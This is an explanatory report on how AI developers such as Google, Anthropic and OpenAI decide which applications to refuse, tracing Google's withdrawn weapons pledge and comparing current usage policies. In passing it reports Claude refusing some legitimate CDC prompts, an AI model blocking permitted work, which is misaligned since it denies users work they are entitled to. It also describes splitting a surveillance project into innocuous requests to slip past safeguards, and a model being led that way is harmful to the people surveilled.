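# How frontier AI developers decide which applications to refuse

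## What does it mean for an AI developer to refuse an application?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which also sells access to other companies' models. Their customers range from individual chat users to defence ministries. An application is a particular use of an AI system, such as credit scoring or drone control, as distinct from the model itself. A developer refuses an application when it decides not to build, sell or permit it, even though a customer would pay for it and the law may well allow it.

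A company that makes specialised software can refuse an application, such as missile guidance, by not writing a program for it. Developers of general-purpose AI mostly lack this option, because the term covers models and systems that can perform a wide range of tasks in different contexts, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. Large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, get this breadth from their training data, which includes web text, books and computer code.

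Claude, Anthropic's main model, has very different uses. In the United States, Anthropic lets paying subscribers connect Claude to their health records so that it can summarise their medical history and explain test results in plain language. Claude has also supplied the language functions of Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's software platform for intelligence and targeting. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, a former Maven technology chief described language models taking in thousands of detections from image-recognition systems and finding patterns in them over time. The newspaper columnist Olson (2026) wrote in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that the model that drafts marketing emails had also been used in an attack on Iran. This is slightly imprecise, since the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of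 models with fewer restrictions for national security customers. But summarising a long medical file takes the same skill as summarising a list of possible targets, and a developer cannot train a model to do only one of them.

Engineers and lawyers call such technology dual use, meaning that it can serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Computer security is the plainest example. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in a version that took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, lets customers look for weaknesses in a network only with the owner's authorisation. The commands could be identical with or without that authorisation, and the developer may be unable to check whether the owner gave it.

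How much a developer knows about how a customer will use its product depends on what it is selling. In its 2018 *AI Principles*, which it has since replaced, Google committed to considering whether it was providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or developing custom solutions. Custom work means building or adapting a system for one customer's purpose, so the developer knows that purpose before it starts. A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model may not learn the customer's purpose until months later, if at all.

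### Three acts of refusal

A developer can decline to build a product, take a deal, or permit a use. Each of these decisions usually falls under a different document or body inside the company.

A company's principles state publicly what it will and will not build. Google's 2018 principles listed application areas in which it would not "design or deploy" AI, including weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people. Such principles guide the company's own engineers and managers but do not bind anyone outside it. The company can also rewrite them, and Google warned at the end of its list that it might change.

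Deals that the principles do not settle go to an internal review. Microsoft staff must refer a proposed product or customer project for a Sensitive Use review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) reports more than 450 such reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly 30% of which concerned custom solutions for customers. A review can end in approval, approval with conditions, or advice to drop the project.

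Developers set limits on what customers may do with a model in a usage policy or an individual contract. Anthropic applies its policy to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who reach Claude through a cloud provider or a reseller, and it may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off those who break the rules. A contract can change the rules for one customer. For example, Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) likewise allows the company to grant exceptions case by case, after it considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply.

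A developer's decision not to build an application is separate from its decision about whether others may use its model in one. Anthropic did not build Maven Smart System. The data company Palantir is the main contractor, and it brought Claude into the system through its own software layer. A promise by Anthropic never to build a targeting platform would therefore not have kept Claude out of one. Only the terms on which Palantir and the Pentagon used the model could have done that. OpenAI's Principles for National Security Partnerships combines a list of uses that the company will not support with a process for deciding the remaining cases. Decisions made through that process are meant to accumulate as precedent, as in common law.

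### Applications, requests and capabilities

A developer's refusal of an application differs from a chatbot's refusal to answer, which is a decision software makes in a moment about a single request. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and has users agree to a usage policy. Training and real-time safeguards act on whatever text comes in, so only the usage policy expresses a decision about applications.

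The two kinds of decision can conflict. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, although Anthropic had no objection to the agency's work. The court found that once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Anthropic also tells customers in its policy that being blocked does not in itself mean they have broken a rule.

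The reverse mismatch, in which a model helps with an application its developer has refused, is harder to catch. Someone who wants to monitor a group of activists could ask a model to transcribe a recording, then sort a list of names by address, then summarise some public posts. A model might reasonably answer each request, because no single prompt need reveal that the project is surveillance.

Developers also hold models back because of what the models can do. The rules are usually set out in a safety framework, a document that ties a model's release to the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a filing under an international reporting scheme, summarizes one. Microsoft assesses whether a model could significantly help someone who is developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or planning highly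 destructive cyberattacks, and whether it can complete expert-level tasks on its own. A model that poses low or medium risk may be released with appropriate safeguards. One that poses high or critical risk needs further review and stronger protection before release, and Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk sufficiently.

A decision to pause a model hardly depends on who the customer is, since a paused model is unavailable to hospitals and armies alike. In an application decision, the company is already willing to release the model and considers what a particular customer means to do with it. Biological weapons fall under both sorts of rule. A model with a poor grasp of biology would easily pass the capability tests, but a customer who tried to design a pathogen with it would still be breaking the usage policy.

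Microsoft distinguishes "restricted uses," which carry specific limits on development or deployment, from "sensitive uses," which require notice to its Office of Responsible AI and extra steps. It also labels some uses "unsupported," which is closer to a warning than a refusal. These are uses for which Microsoft did not design or evaluate the system, or which it recommends that customers avoid.

### Red lines and balancing tests

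A red line is a use that the developer says it will refuse whatever the expected benefit. A balancing test allows a project only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms by a stated margin. Google's 2018 list contained both. For technologies that posed a material risk of harm, the company would go ahead only where it believed "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", but it did not quantify "substantially". The items that followed, on weapons, surveillance and breaches of international law, included no balancing test.

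Suppose a police force asks a developer for a system that matches faces on street cameras against a file of wanted people. The force expects the system to find forty fugitives a year who would otherwise stay free, and to cause four wrongful arrests. A developer with a red line against face recognition for the police declines regardless of these numbers. A developer with a balancing test must decide how many correct arrests make up for a wrongful one, account for harms that are harder to count, such as people staying away from demonstrations, and then judge whether the benefits exceed the harms by the required margin. If a better camera later cuts the wrongful arrests from four to one, the developer with the balancing test may well change its decision, while the developer with the red line will still decline.

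A developer that draws a red line also rules out beneficial uses, such as searching for a missing child. A balancing test can allow those uses, but it relies on estimates made by the developer, which earns money if it approves the application.

*Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a Microsoft training module, describes a real request much like this one. A law enforcement agency wanted face recognition for checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, checking people into prison and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The reviewers would not support the traffic-stop use because they judged that neither the technology nor its surroundings were mature enough to limit the harm from the system's mistakes. The module adds that studies have found AI more likely to misidentify women and minorities. The reviewers agreed to a trial version for the prison, provided that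 humans kept control and the customer trained its staff. Their reasoning resembles a balancing test but is looser, since Microsoft names no margin by which the benefits had to exceed the harms. They called the traffic-stop use premature, which leaves room for a different answer once the technology improves.

Other developers would treat the same agency differently. Anthropic forbids customers from tracking people without their consent by monitoring their biometrics or movements, and gives face recognition as an example. On a plain reading, that rules out the traffic stops, and probably the prison too unless the prisoners consented. OpenAI forbids customers from using its services for face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, or for real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. A prison is not a public space, but OpenAI requires its approval for any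 law enforcement purpose, so a prison project that complied with the database rule would still need that approval.

A published prohibition is not always a red line, because the company may keep the power to grant exceptions. When it does, outsiders cannot tell from the text which rules it would waive for certain customers. Negotiation can reveal this, as when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to lift its restrictions on Claude. The company agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop two, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

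### Whose interests are at stake

Users, who type the requests, want a tool that does what they ask and does not stop them without good reason. The customer who signs the contract is often a separate agency or firm, which wants a supplier whose terms will not change after it has built systems on the model. The people affected by an application are usually not party to the contract. For example, a driver whom a camera mistakes for a fugitive wants not to be arrested, and a loan applicant wants a decision based on the facts.

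Investors want revenue and growth, and refusals can be expensive: Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. Competitors want the business that a company loses by refusing. Governments want capable systems on their own terms. According to the court, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. As lawmakers, governments also want developers to keep dangerous uses away from the public, which can require the same power to refuse that a defence ministry resents.

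Staff want to be able to defend their work. They have no vote on contracts, but a developer cannot easily replace them. CSIS recounts that in 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, the military programme that later produced Maven Smart System, after its employees protested.

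## What did Google promise not to build, and why did it drop the promise?

Google's first reported promise about military AI dates from 2014, four years before the Maven protest, when it bought the AI lab DeepMind. Turner (2026), a research scientist who resigned over Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google had explicitly promised never to use the lab's AI for military or weapons purposes. Turner also reproduces an interview in which a journalist described the promise as a signed contract, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and still runs it, did not dispute that description. In an article on the Oxford Martin School's website, the early investor Jaan Tallinn recalls that Google's offer was not the best financially and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised to create an ethics board, though he had not seen the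 details of the negotiations.

Outsiders therefore know the terms only second-hand. They reportedly covered every military purpose, including medicine and logistics, but applied only to DeepMind's technology. Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing power and software, could still sell other AI to armed forces.

### Project Maven

Google Cloud signed a contract under Project Maven in September 2017. The Pentagon wanted AI that could identify objects in drone video, which its analysts otherwise had to watch themselves. According to 9to5Google, Google provided open-source object recognition software already available to its cloud customers, and said the military would use it only on unclassified data, to flag images for people to review. Diane Greene, then head of Google Cloud, later called this low-resolution object identification and said its main aim was to save lives.

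The technology site Gizmodo revealed the contract in March 2018 and reported that it had already worried and angered Google's employees. By 4 April, more than 3,100 of them, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a protest letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) pointed out that the Pentagon could use the same image analysis to improve the targeting of drone strikes. The signatories wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked Pichai to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018).

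Google defended the contract at first. Greene did so at a companywide meeting, and a spokesman said that most of the signatures dated from before the company had a chance to explain itself. Google also described the work as "non-offensive", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Fortune (2018) reported that about a dozen employees resigned in May. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) described these as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision, and counted nearly 4,000 signatures. More than 90 academics then published an open letter urging Google to end the work and support a treaty against autonomous weapons, according to a summary by Stanford CIS.

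On Friday 1 June, Greene told staff at Google Cloud's weekly meeting that there would be no follow-on contract. According to Gizmodo's sources, as relayed in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), she said that the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google had taken on Maven when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) wrote in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that the company hoped to prevent a rebellion. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Google's leaders had come to think the work was wrong.

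Google did not cancel the contract either. Greene wrote in a Google post a week later that the company "honors its contracts" and would fulfil its obligations. The deal was for 18 months, according to an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2018), and it ran into 2019, although staff had asked Google to end it immediately. Google answered their other demand, for a policy, on 7 June.

### The principles of June 2018

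Pichai published seven principles that day and called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Most of them concern how to build AI: avoid unfair bias, test for safety, protect privacy, keep systems under appropriate human direction. The refusals came in a separate list, headed "AI applications we will not pursue". Google named four areas:

1. Technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm". Projects with a material risk of harm had to pass the balancing test on benefits and risks, and Google would add safety constraints.
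2. Weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury.
3. Surveillance technologies, if the way they collect or use information breaks "internationally accepted norms".
4. Technologies with a purpose that goes against "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The item on overall harm allows projects with large enough benefits, even though the heading suggests that all four items are red lines. The item also adds little, because Google had already said in its first principle that it would go ahead where the likely benefits "substantially exceed" the foreseeable risks.

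The weapons item depends on a technology's main purpose, so a reviewer does not need to estimate how many lives it might save. The words "or implementation" widen the item to cover a system that engineers designed for something harmless but a customer installed mainly to hurt people. Google's new rule may not have excluded Maven itself, because it is debatable whether software that sorts drone footage "directly" facilitates injury.

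Google promised only to avoid surveillance that breaks internationally accepted norms, and it named no treaty, court or other body whose norms would count. States disagree about how far police may go in intercepting calls or filming streets, so the promise left the company plenty of room to find a project acceptable.

The item on international law and human rights applies an outside standard to a technology's purpose. If Google built a system to help a government find tax fraud, and the government then used it to find dissidents, Google could say that it had kept its word because it had built the system for a lawful purpose.

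The staff had asked for a broader ban on all "warfare technology," which would include much that is not a weapon. They also wanted the policy to be enforced and to cover Google's contractors, whom Google's list left out. An Associated Press story published by CBS News, *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, noted that Pichai had not specified how Google or its parent company, Alphabet, would be accountable for following the principles.

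For dual-use technologies that were not plainly in any of the four areas, Google said it would judge the likely uses by four factors:

- **Primary purpose and use:** what the technology is mainly for, and how closely it is related to a harmful use or adaptable to one.
- **Nature and uniqueness:** whether Google would be supplying something unique or something generally available.
- **Scale:** whether the use would have a significant impact.
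- **Nature of Google's involvement:** how far Google would tailor the technology to the customer, from general-purpose tools to custom work.

In Maven's case, the factors conflict. The software was open source and already on offer to other customers, so the Pentagon could probably have got something similar elsewhere, which counts in favour of the contract. But finding a vehicle in a drone's video is very close to finding a vehicle to strike, which counts against it. Google did not say which factor should prevail, so two conscientious reviewers could easily have disagreed about Maven even if they agreed on every fact.

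Google also said it would keep working with the military. Pichai listed cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and said the company would look for more ways to help. Greene added productivity tools and other cloud projects, but acknowledged that Google could not control every downstream use of its technology. Even so, DeepLearning.AI's *Google revises AI principles lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* says the exclusions set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft.

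In the same year, DeepMind and its founders made a stricter promise by signing the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge. They promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, signed it too. The pledge contains no balancing test, and because it came from an outside organisation, the Future of Life Institute, Google could not edit it as it could its own principles. Turner later used the pledge to try to persuade Dean to oppose a new Pentagon agreement.

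### The JEDI withdrawal

The new principles soon came up in a much larger deal, the Pentagon's Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) cloud computing contract, which could last a decade. On 8 October 2018 Google said it would not compete for the contract. Nix (2018) valued it at up to $10 billion in *Google won't bid on $10 billion Pentagon cloud computing deal*.

Google's spokesperson gave two reasons for dropping out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract. The company "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles", and parts of the contract were outside the scope of its government certifications (Fox Business, *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*). The spokesperson also said Google would have bid for portions of JEDI if the Pentagon had opened it to several vendors (Bloomberg, *Google Drops Out of Pentagon's $10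 Billion Cloud Competition*, 2018).

Turner's claim that the 2018 principles made Google give up the $10 billion JEDI contract is stronger than the company's own explanation supports. Google lacked some of the certifications for the work and was not certain to win, so it gave up only a chance at the contract. It was also willing to take part of JEDI, which shows that it did not object to having the Pentagon as a cloud customer. The principles may well have tipped the decision, but nobody outside Google can tell whether it would have bid without them.

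JEDI was for storage and computing power, which a customer can use for almost anything. The phrase "couldn't be assured" shows that Google treated being unable to rule out a forbidden weapon as a reason to stay away, even though it had not identified one in the contract. This standard is stricter than the wording of the weapons item requires, and Google did not hold to it. In April 2026 it signed a classified agreement that lets the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose.

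### What changed on 4 February 2025

Google replaced the whole text of its AI principles on 4 February 2025. The seven objectives became three broad headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and "collaborative progress, together". Google also removed the list of applications it would not pursue. The table below compares the old wording with the new page, *Our AI Principles*.

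| Subject | 2018 principles | Principles since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy AI whose principal purpose or implementation is injury to people | No mention |
| Surveillance | Google will not design or deploy AI for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No mention |
| International law and human rights | Google will not build technologies whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight, due diligence and feedback should align with them, and with user goals and social responsibility |
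| Benefits and risks | Benefits must substantially outweigh any material risk of harm | Likely overall benefits should substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
| Technologies with several uses | Four factors for judging likely uses | No list of factors |
| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |

Google kept the balancing test almost word for word. In 2018, a project had to pass that test and also fall outside the exclusions. Since 2025, the test has been the main rule in the principles for deciding whether to build something at all, and Google lists it under "bold innovation."

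The current text also still refers to international law, but only as one of several things with which Google tries to align its oversight. Under the 2018 text, a purpose that violated international law was enough to end a project. A company could satisfy the current wording by setting up a good review process, whatever that process approved.

James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Hassabis announced the change in Google's *Responsible AI*, a blog post mostly about the company's annual report on AI safety work and an updated safety framework. The post went a little further than the principles page. It said Google's work would "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", and that Google would assess whether "the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks". Google would also consider whether an engagement needed custom research and development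 or relied on general-purpose, widely available technology. This combines two of the 2018 factors, uniqueness and the nature of Google's involvement. The post did not explain whether custom work would count for or against an engagement, though a company is presumably more responsible for a system it builds to order.

The post does not contain the words "weapon" or "surveillance". Manyika and Hassabis wrote that they were "updating" the principles, and a reader who had not seen the 2018 list would not have known that Google was withdrawing anything. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson referred it to the same post. Google did leave Pichai's 2018 article online, with a note at the top that the principles had changed.

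### Google's reasons and its critics

Manyika and Hassabis gave several reasons for the revision. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. The G7 countries, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had published frameworks that companies could now look to. Google had also learned more about AI's potential and risks. Finally, there was a global competition for leadership in AI. They believed that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to create AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

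Only the point about global competition bears on weapons. The spread of general-purpose AI is a reason to write broader principles, but hardly a reason to delete this exclusion. Injury is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model, so the 2018 wording would probably have let Google sell one to an army anyway. The exclusion did clearly prevent custom work on weapons. Outside frameworks do not replace it. Google bases its annual report on one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is a method for managing the risks of AI systems and does not settle whether a company should make weapons.

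In the interview that Turner reproduces, Hassabis later defended the change more directly. He said that the world had become "a much more dangerous place" and that nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win. He also gave a commercial reason that the blog post had left out, which was that working with governments lets Google work with other regulated industries, such as banking and health care.

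The security argument is a serious one. If democracies face armed rivals who use AI, a capable company that refuses all weapons work leaves its own side weaker, and the people it declines to defend may be harmed as a result. Turner replies that this would justify some military work, but not removing every limit. In March 2026, Turner drafted a 25-page framework for Google to show that there was a middle course. It would have allowed missile defence, logistics and much intelligence analysis, while requiring appropriate human control over each use of force and prohibiting AI profiling of people not already under investigation. Turner sent it to Hassabis, who referred it to two senior policy staff, but Turner never received their assessment.

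Other critics had objected as soon as the revision appeared. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, replied to the point about democracy that people wrongly targeted by an AI system would take little comfort in knowing that a democracy operates it. EFF argued that Google made the change for money, because it did not want to miss out while governments were spending heavily on defence and surveillance technology. That is plausible, but EFF inferred it from the market and had no evidence from inside the company. EFF also wrote that all four of the old exclusions were gone. This is right about weapons and surveillance, but the balancing test and the reference to international law remain in a weaker form.

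*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group in Washington, criticised the new commitments as imprecise. It also drew attention to the date. President Trump had just overturned his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, and Pichai had attended Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. Google could have wanted to please the new administration, or it could have wanted the change for some time and expected less trouble over it in 2025. The timing is equally consistent with both explanations, and Google has not said anything that would settle the question.

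Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, said that removing the pledge was "erasing the work" of many activists and people at Google, and that the company would now probably work on technology that can kill people directly (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). A Google employee told Truthout that many colleagues still felt the company should stay out of the business of war.

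US senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch complained in a U.S. Senate letter (2025) to Pichai that the blog post did not mention the removal of the old commitments and gave no guidance on what Google would or would not develop. They asked why Google had dropped the limits and whether it was already developing or deploying anything that could count as a weapon. They also asked Google to promise to consult workers, experts and affected communities before starting any project that conflicted with the 2018 text.

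Hassabis later said in the interview that "nothing's changed about our principles," because the fundamental thing had always been to weigh benefits against harms and to require that the benefits be substantially greater. The 2018 text did include that balancing test, but it also had exclusions for weapons and surveillance that applied regardless of benefit, and those exclusions are gone. Turner also objects that weighing each case as it comes is not a principle, since a principle should commit you in advance so that you cannot talk yourself out of it later. That goes a bit too far, because a demanding balancing test can restrain a company if somebody independent checks the estimates. However, Google's principles do not require it to publish its estimates or show them to anyone outside.

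### The principles in late 2026

Google has kept the 2025 wording of its principles and has not restored the exclusions for weapons and surveillance. When ConductAtlas captured the principles on 24 September 2026, the sentences on benefits and risks, human oversight and international law were intact. ConductAtlas had recorded no change by its last capture on 21 October.

Google can still refuse military work under the new text. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). But Google no longer publicly states which projects it will refuse, so employees have lost a text they could cite against contracts they disliked.

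Staff protests have also become less effective. Nolan (2026) recalls that the 2018 revolt made Google wary of any work for the US defence industry. In April 2026 more than 600 employees, including Turner, signed a letter asking Pichai to turn down classified AI contracts, but Google agreed to such a contract anyway. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had joined to work on routing power through electrical grids, took sick leave and holiday the day after Google announced the agreement. Liguori resigned in October over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries (Biddle, 2026).

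Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that Google told the BBC it reviews all such contracts for compliance with its usage policies and AI principles. It also reports that one DeepMind employee told the BBC resignations might not worry the company much because, although many of those who joined for its original mission could leave, there is "a pipeline of people at the start of the careers" who could replace them.

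In March 2026, while Google was negotiating the classified agreement, the New York Times reported that some defence officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 under pressure from its staff and might do so again.

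## Which uses do developers' published policies forbid?

Google's principles no longer name any use that the company refuses, but its customers must still follow the prohibitions in its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). That policy is dated 17 December 2024, seven weeks before Google rewrote its principles. ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), which tracks the policy, shows the same date in its last capture, from 21 October 2026. Google therefore dropped its own weapons pledge without changing the rules for its customers.

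Anthropic's and OpenAI's current policies are much more recent, taking effect on 12 November and 20 November 2026. The three companies differ greatly in how much detail they give. Anthropic's policy runs to 17 pages and has 15 sections of prohibitions that apply to everyone. Google has only a few clauses on each subject and spreads its rules over several documents. One is an acceptable use policy for cloud customers (Google, 2026), which Google revised in February and has since replaced.

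### A comparison of five providers

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The researchers collected the terms in November 2025. They listed every clause of Anthropic's policy, which was the most detailed, and looked for counterparts in the other four. They added any clauses that Anthropic's policy lacked, then sorted the full list into 15 categories.

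Anthropic had terms in all 15 categories, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in eight and xAI in seven. All five prohibited illegal activity, incitement to violence and harm to children. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had terms against developing or designing weapons.

These counts favour Anthropic and OpenAI somewhat, because the categories come from those two companies' own headings. A company with a blank in the comparison may still have a rule on that subject. The comparison lists no surveillance category for Google, for example, but notes that Google had a clause against tracking people without consent. OpenAI had no category for critical infrastructure, but it required human review before anyone automated high-stakes decisions in that area.

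The table below uses the current policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the findings of Davidson and colleagues for xAI and DeepSeek.

| Use | Anthropic (12 November 2026) | OpenAI (20 November 2026) | Google (17 December 2024) | xAI (as of November 2025) | DeepSeek (as of November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
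| Surveillance and biometric identification | Forbidden without the person's consent | Forbidden in real time in public spaces; face databases need consent | Tracking forbidden without consent | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Automated decisions about credit, jobs or benefits | Allowed with qualified human review and disclosure | Allowed with human review | Allowed with human supervision | Restricted in a single clause | Not mentioned |
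| Political campaigning | Allowed unless deceptive | Forbidden | Misleading content forbidden | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Sexual content | Forbidden | Forbidden if violent, non-consensual or involving minors | Forbidden | Forbidden if involving minors | Forbidden |
| Critical infrastructure | Attacks forbidden; some control of equipment allowed on conditions | High-stakes actions allowed with human review | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

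A company whose policy does not mention weapons may still forbid some weapons work through its ban on illegal activity. Such a ban would cover arms smuggling but not licensed missile manufacturing. Whether a use is forbidden can also depend on which of a company's documents applies. The terms that Davidson and colleagues collected from DeepSeek contain nothing on weapons, but the licence that DeepSeek attached to its V3 model in December 2024 forbids all military use. Meta, which was not in the study, forbids military and espionage uses in its Llama 4 policy, although it has made an exception for US national security agencies since 2024.

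Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies on political campaigning have diverged. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that Anthropic's previous policy barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", but the new one does not. A candidate's staff can now use Claude to write to tenants about rents and to farmers about subsidies, as long as the letters are truthful and openly come from the campaign. OpenAI prohibits the use of its services for political campaigning and lobbying, whether or not anyone is deceived. Anthropic's rule targets lies, which do the most obvious damage, but truthful letters can also do harm if a candidate makes each group a promise that the others never hear about.

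Anthropic tightened its rules on deception at the same time. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had been using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this, but the rules were spread across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. It has now put them in one section, which covers commercial as well as political deception and also bans planting misleading material in the sources that search engines and AI systems use for their answers.

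Developers differ just as much over sexual content. Anthropic forbids any depiction of sex acts, including in fiction, while OpenAI has no general ban on explicit material about consenting adults. Davidson and colleagues found that xAI's terms prohibited sexual exploitation of children but did not specifically address non-consensual intimate images of adults. Within weeks of their review, users were having Grok undress women in photographs, and the researchers cite a count of at least 20,000 sexualised images since 25 December 2025. The missing clause cannot fully explain this, because some of the images showed children and so broke xAI's existing terms. Anthropic's and DeepSeek's policies had the same gap for adults at the time, though Anthropic has since closed it.

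### How the prohibitions are worded

OpenAI forbids customers from using its services for "real money gambling". The clause contains no exceptions or conditions, so it covers a licensed bookmaker in a country where betting is legal as well as an illegal casino. The rule is short and easy to remember, but it doesn't specify which gambling-related uses it covers. OpenAI presumably objects to using a model to take bets, but perhaps not to using one to check a casino's tax return.

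Anthropic states that it does not categorically exclude any industry. It bases its restrictions on how a customer uses the model. An arms manufacturer can therefore use Claude to run its payroll but not to design artillery shells.

Other bans have exceptions for approved customers. OpenAI forbids national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses "without our review and approval". Approval may require written terms, and it covers only the partner, use and conditions OpenAI has agreed to. A police force with permission to search its old case files with GPT, for example, would need new approval before using the model to monitor suspects.

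The approval process can prevent people from using OpenAI's models. Davidson and colleagues found no direct link to the process in the 2025 terms and warned that researchers with military or security funding might have to avoid the models altogether. The scope of the exceptions is also unclear. OpenAI introduces its privacy prohibitions with "you may never" but later reserves the power to lift "certain restrictions" without listing them.

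Google has broader grounds for exceptions. It may allow an otherwise forbidden use for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. Google can apply this last ground to almost any of its prohibitions.

Anthropic's verification programmes for computer security and the life sciences adjust a model's safeguards for accepted customers, so that automatic filters interrupt legitimate work less often. The prohibitions still apply to these customers. A verified security tester, for example, still needs permission from the owner of the network.

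#### Conditional permission

For decisions about credit, jobs, housing and benefits, the usual form is permission with conditions. Anthropic has the most elaborate version. It lists 11 "High-risk Areas", from medical diagnosis to immigration status, and imposes two duties on anyone who uses Claude for a recommendation about an individual in one of them:

- **Human review:** a qualified person must meaningfully review the recommendation before anyone acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. "Qualified" means having the training or experience to judge the output, and a licence where the law requires one.
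- **Disclosure:** the person who receives the advice, or whom the decision concerns, must learn that AI helped to produce it. The customer does not have to name Claude or Anthropic.

Suppose a landlord has Claude rank forty applications for a flat. Under these rules, someone who understands tenant selection must check the ranking and be able to change it, and the landlord must tell applicants that AI is involved. If the landlord instead gives Claude a fixed formula, such as income divided by rent, neither duty applies, because Claude exercises no judgment about the applicants. Customers could therefore avoid both duties by writing an unfair formula and having Claude apply it.

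Anthropic also waives the human review, where the law permits, for some decisions entirely in the person's favour. An insurer can let Claude approve a claim in full without review, but a partial payment needs one. This concentrates review on the decisions where an error would hurt the individual most. It does little to protect other policyholders, who pay for claims that Claude wrongly approves.

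The 2026 revision extended these duties to anyone who makes a high-risk recommendation, including an employer who ranks job candidates for its own purposes. Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, which explained the 2025 version, had described them as requirements for "consumer-facing" uses. Rijo notes that the revision also removed automatically generated content for publication from the high-risk list. The high-risk rules therefore no longer require a news site that publishes articles by Claude to have a person review them or to tell readers about the AI.

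Anthropic forbids customers from using Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, charge, arrest, sentence or release early, even if a judge reviews every suggestion. Immigration and asylum decisions are on the conditional list, so a government could have Claude recommend refusing an asylum claim, subject to human review, but could not have it recommend a prisoner's early release. A mistake may have worse consequences in the asylum case, and Anthropic does not explain in the policy why it treats the two differently.

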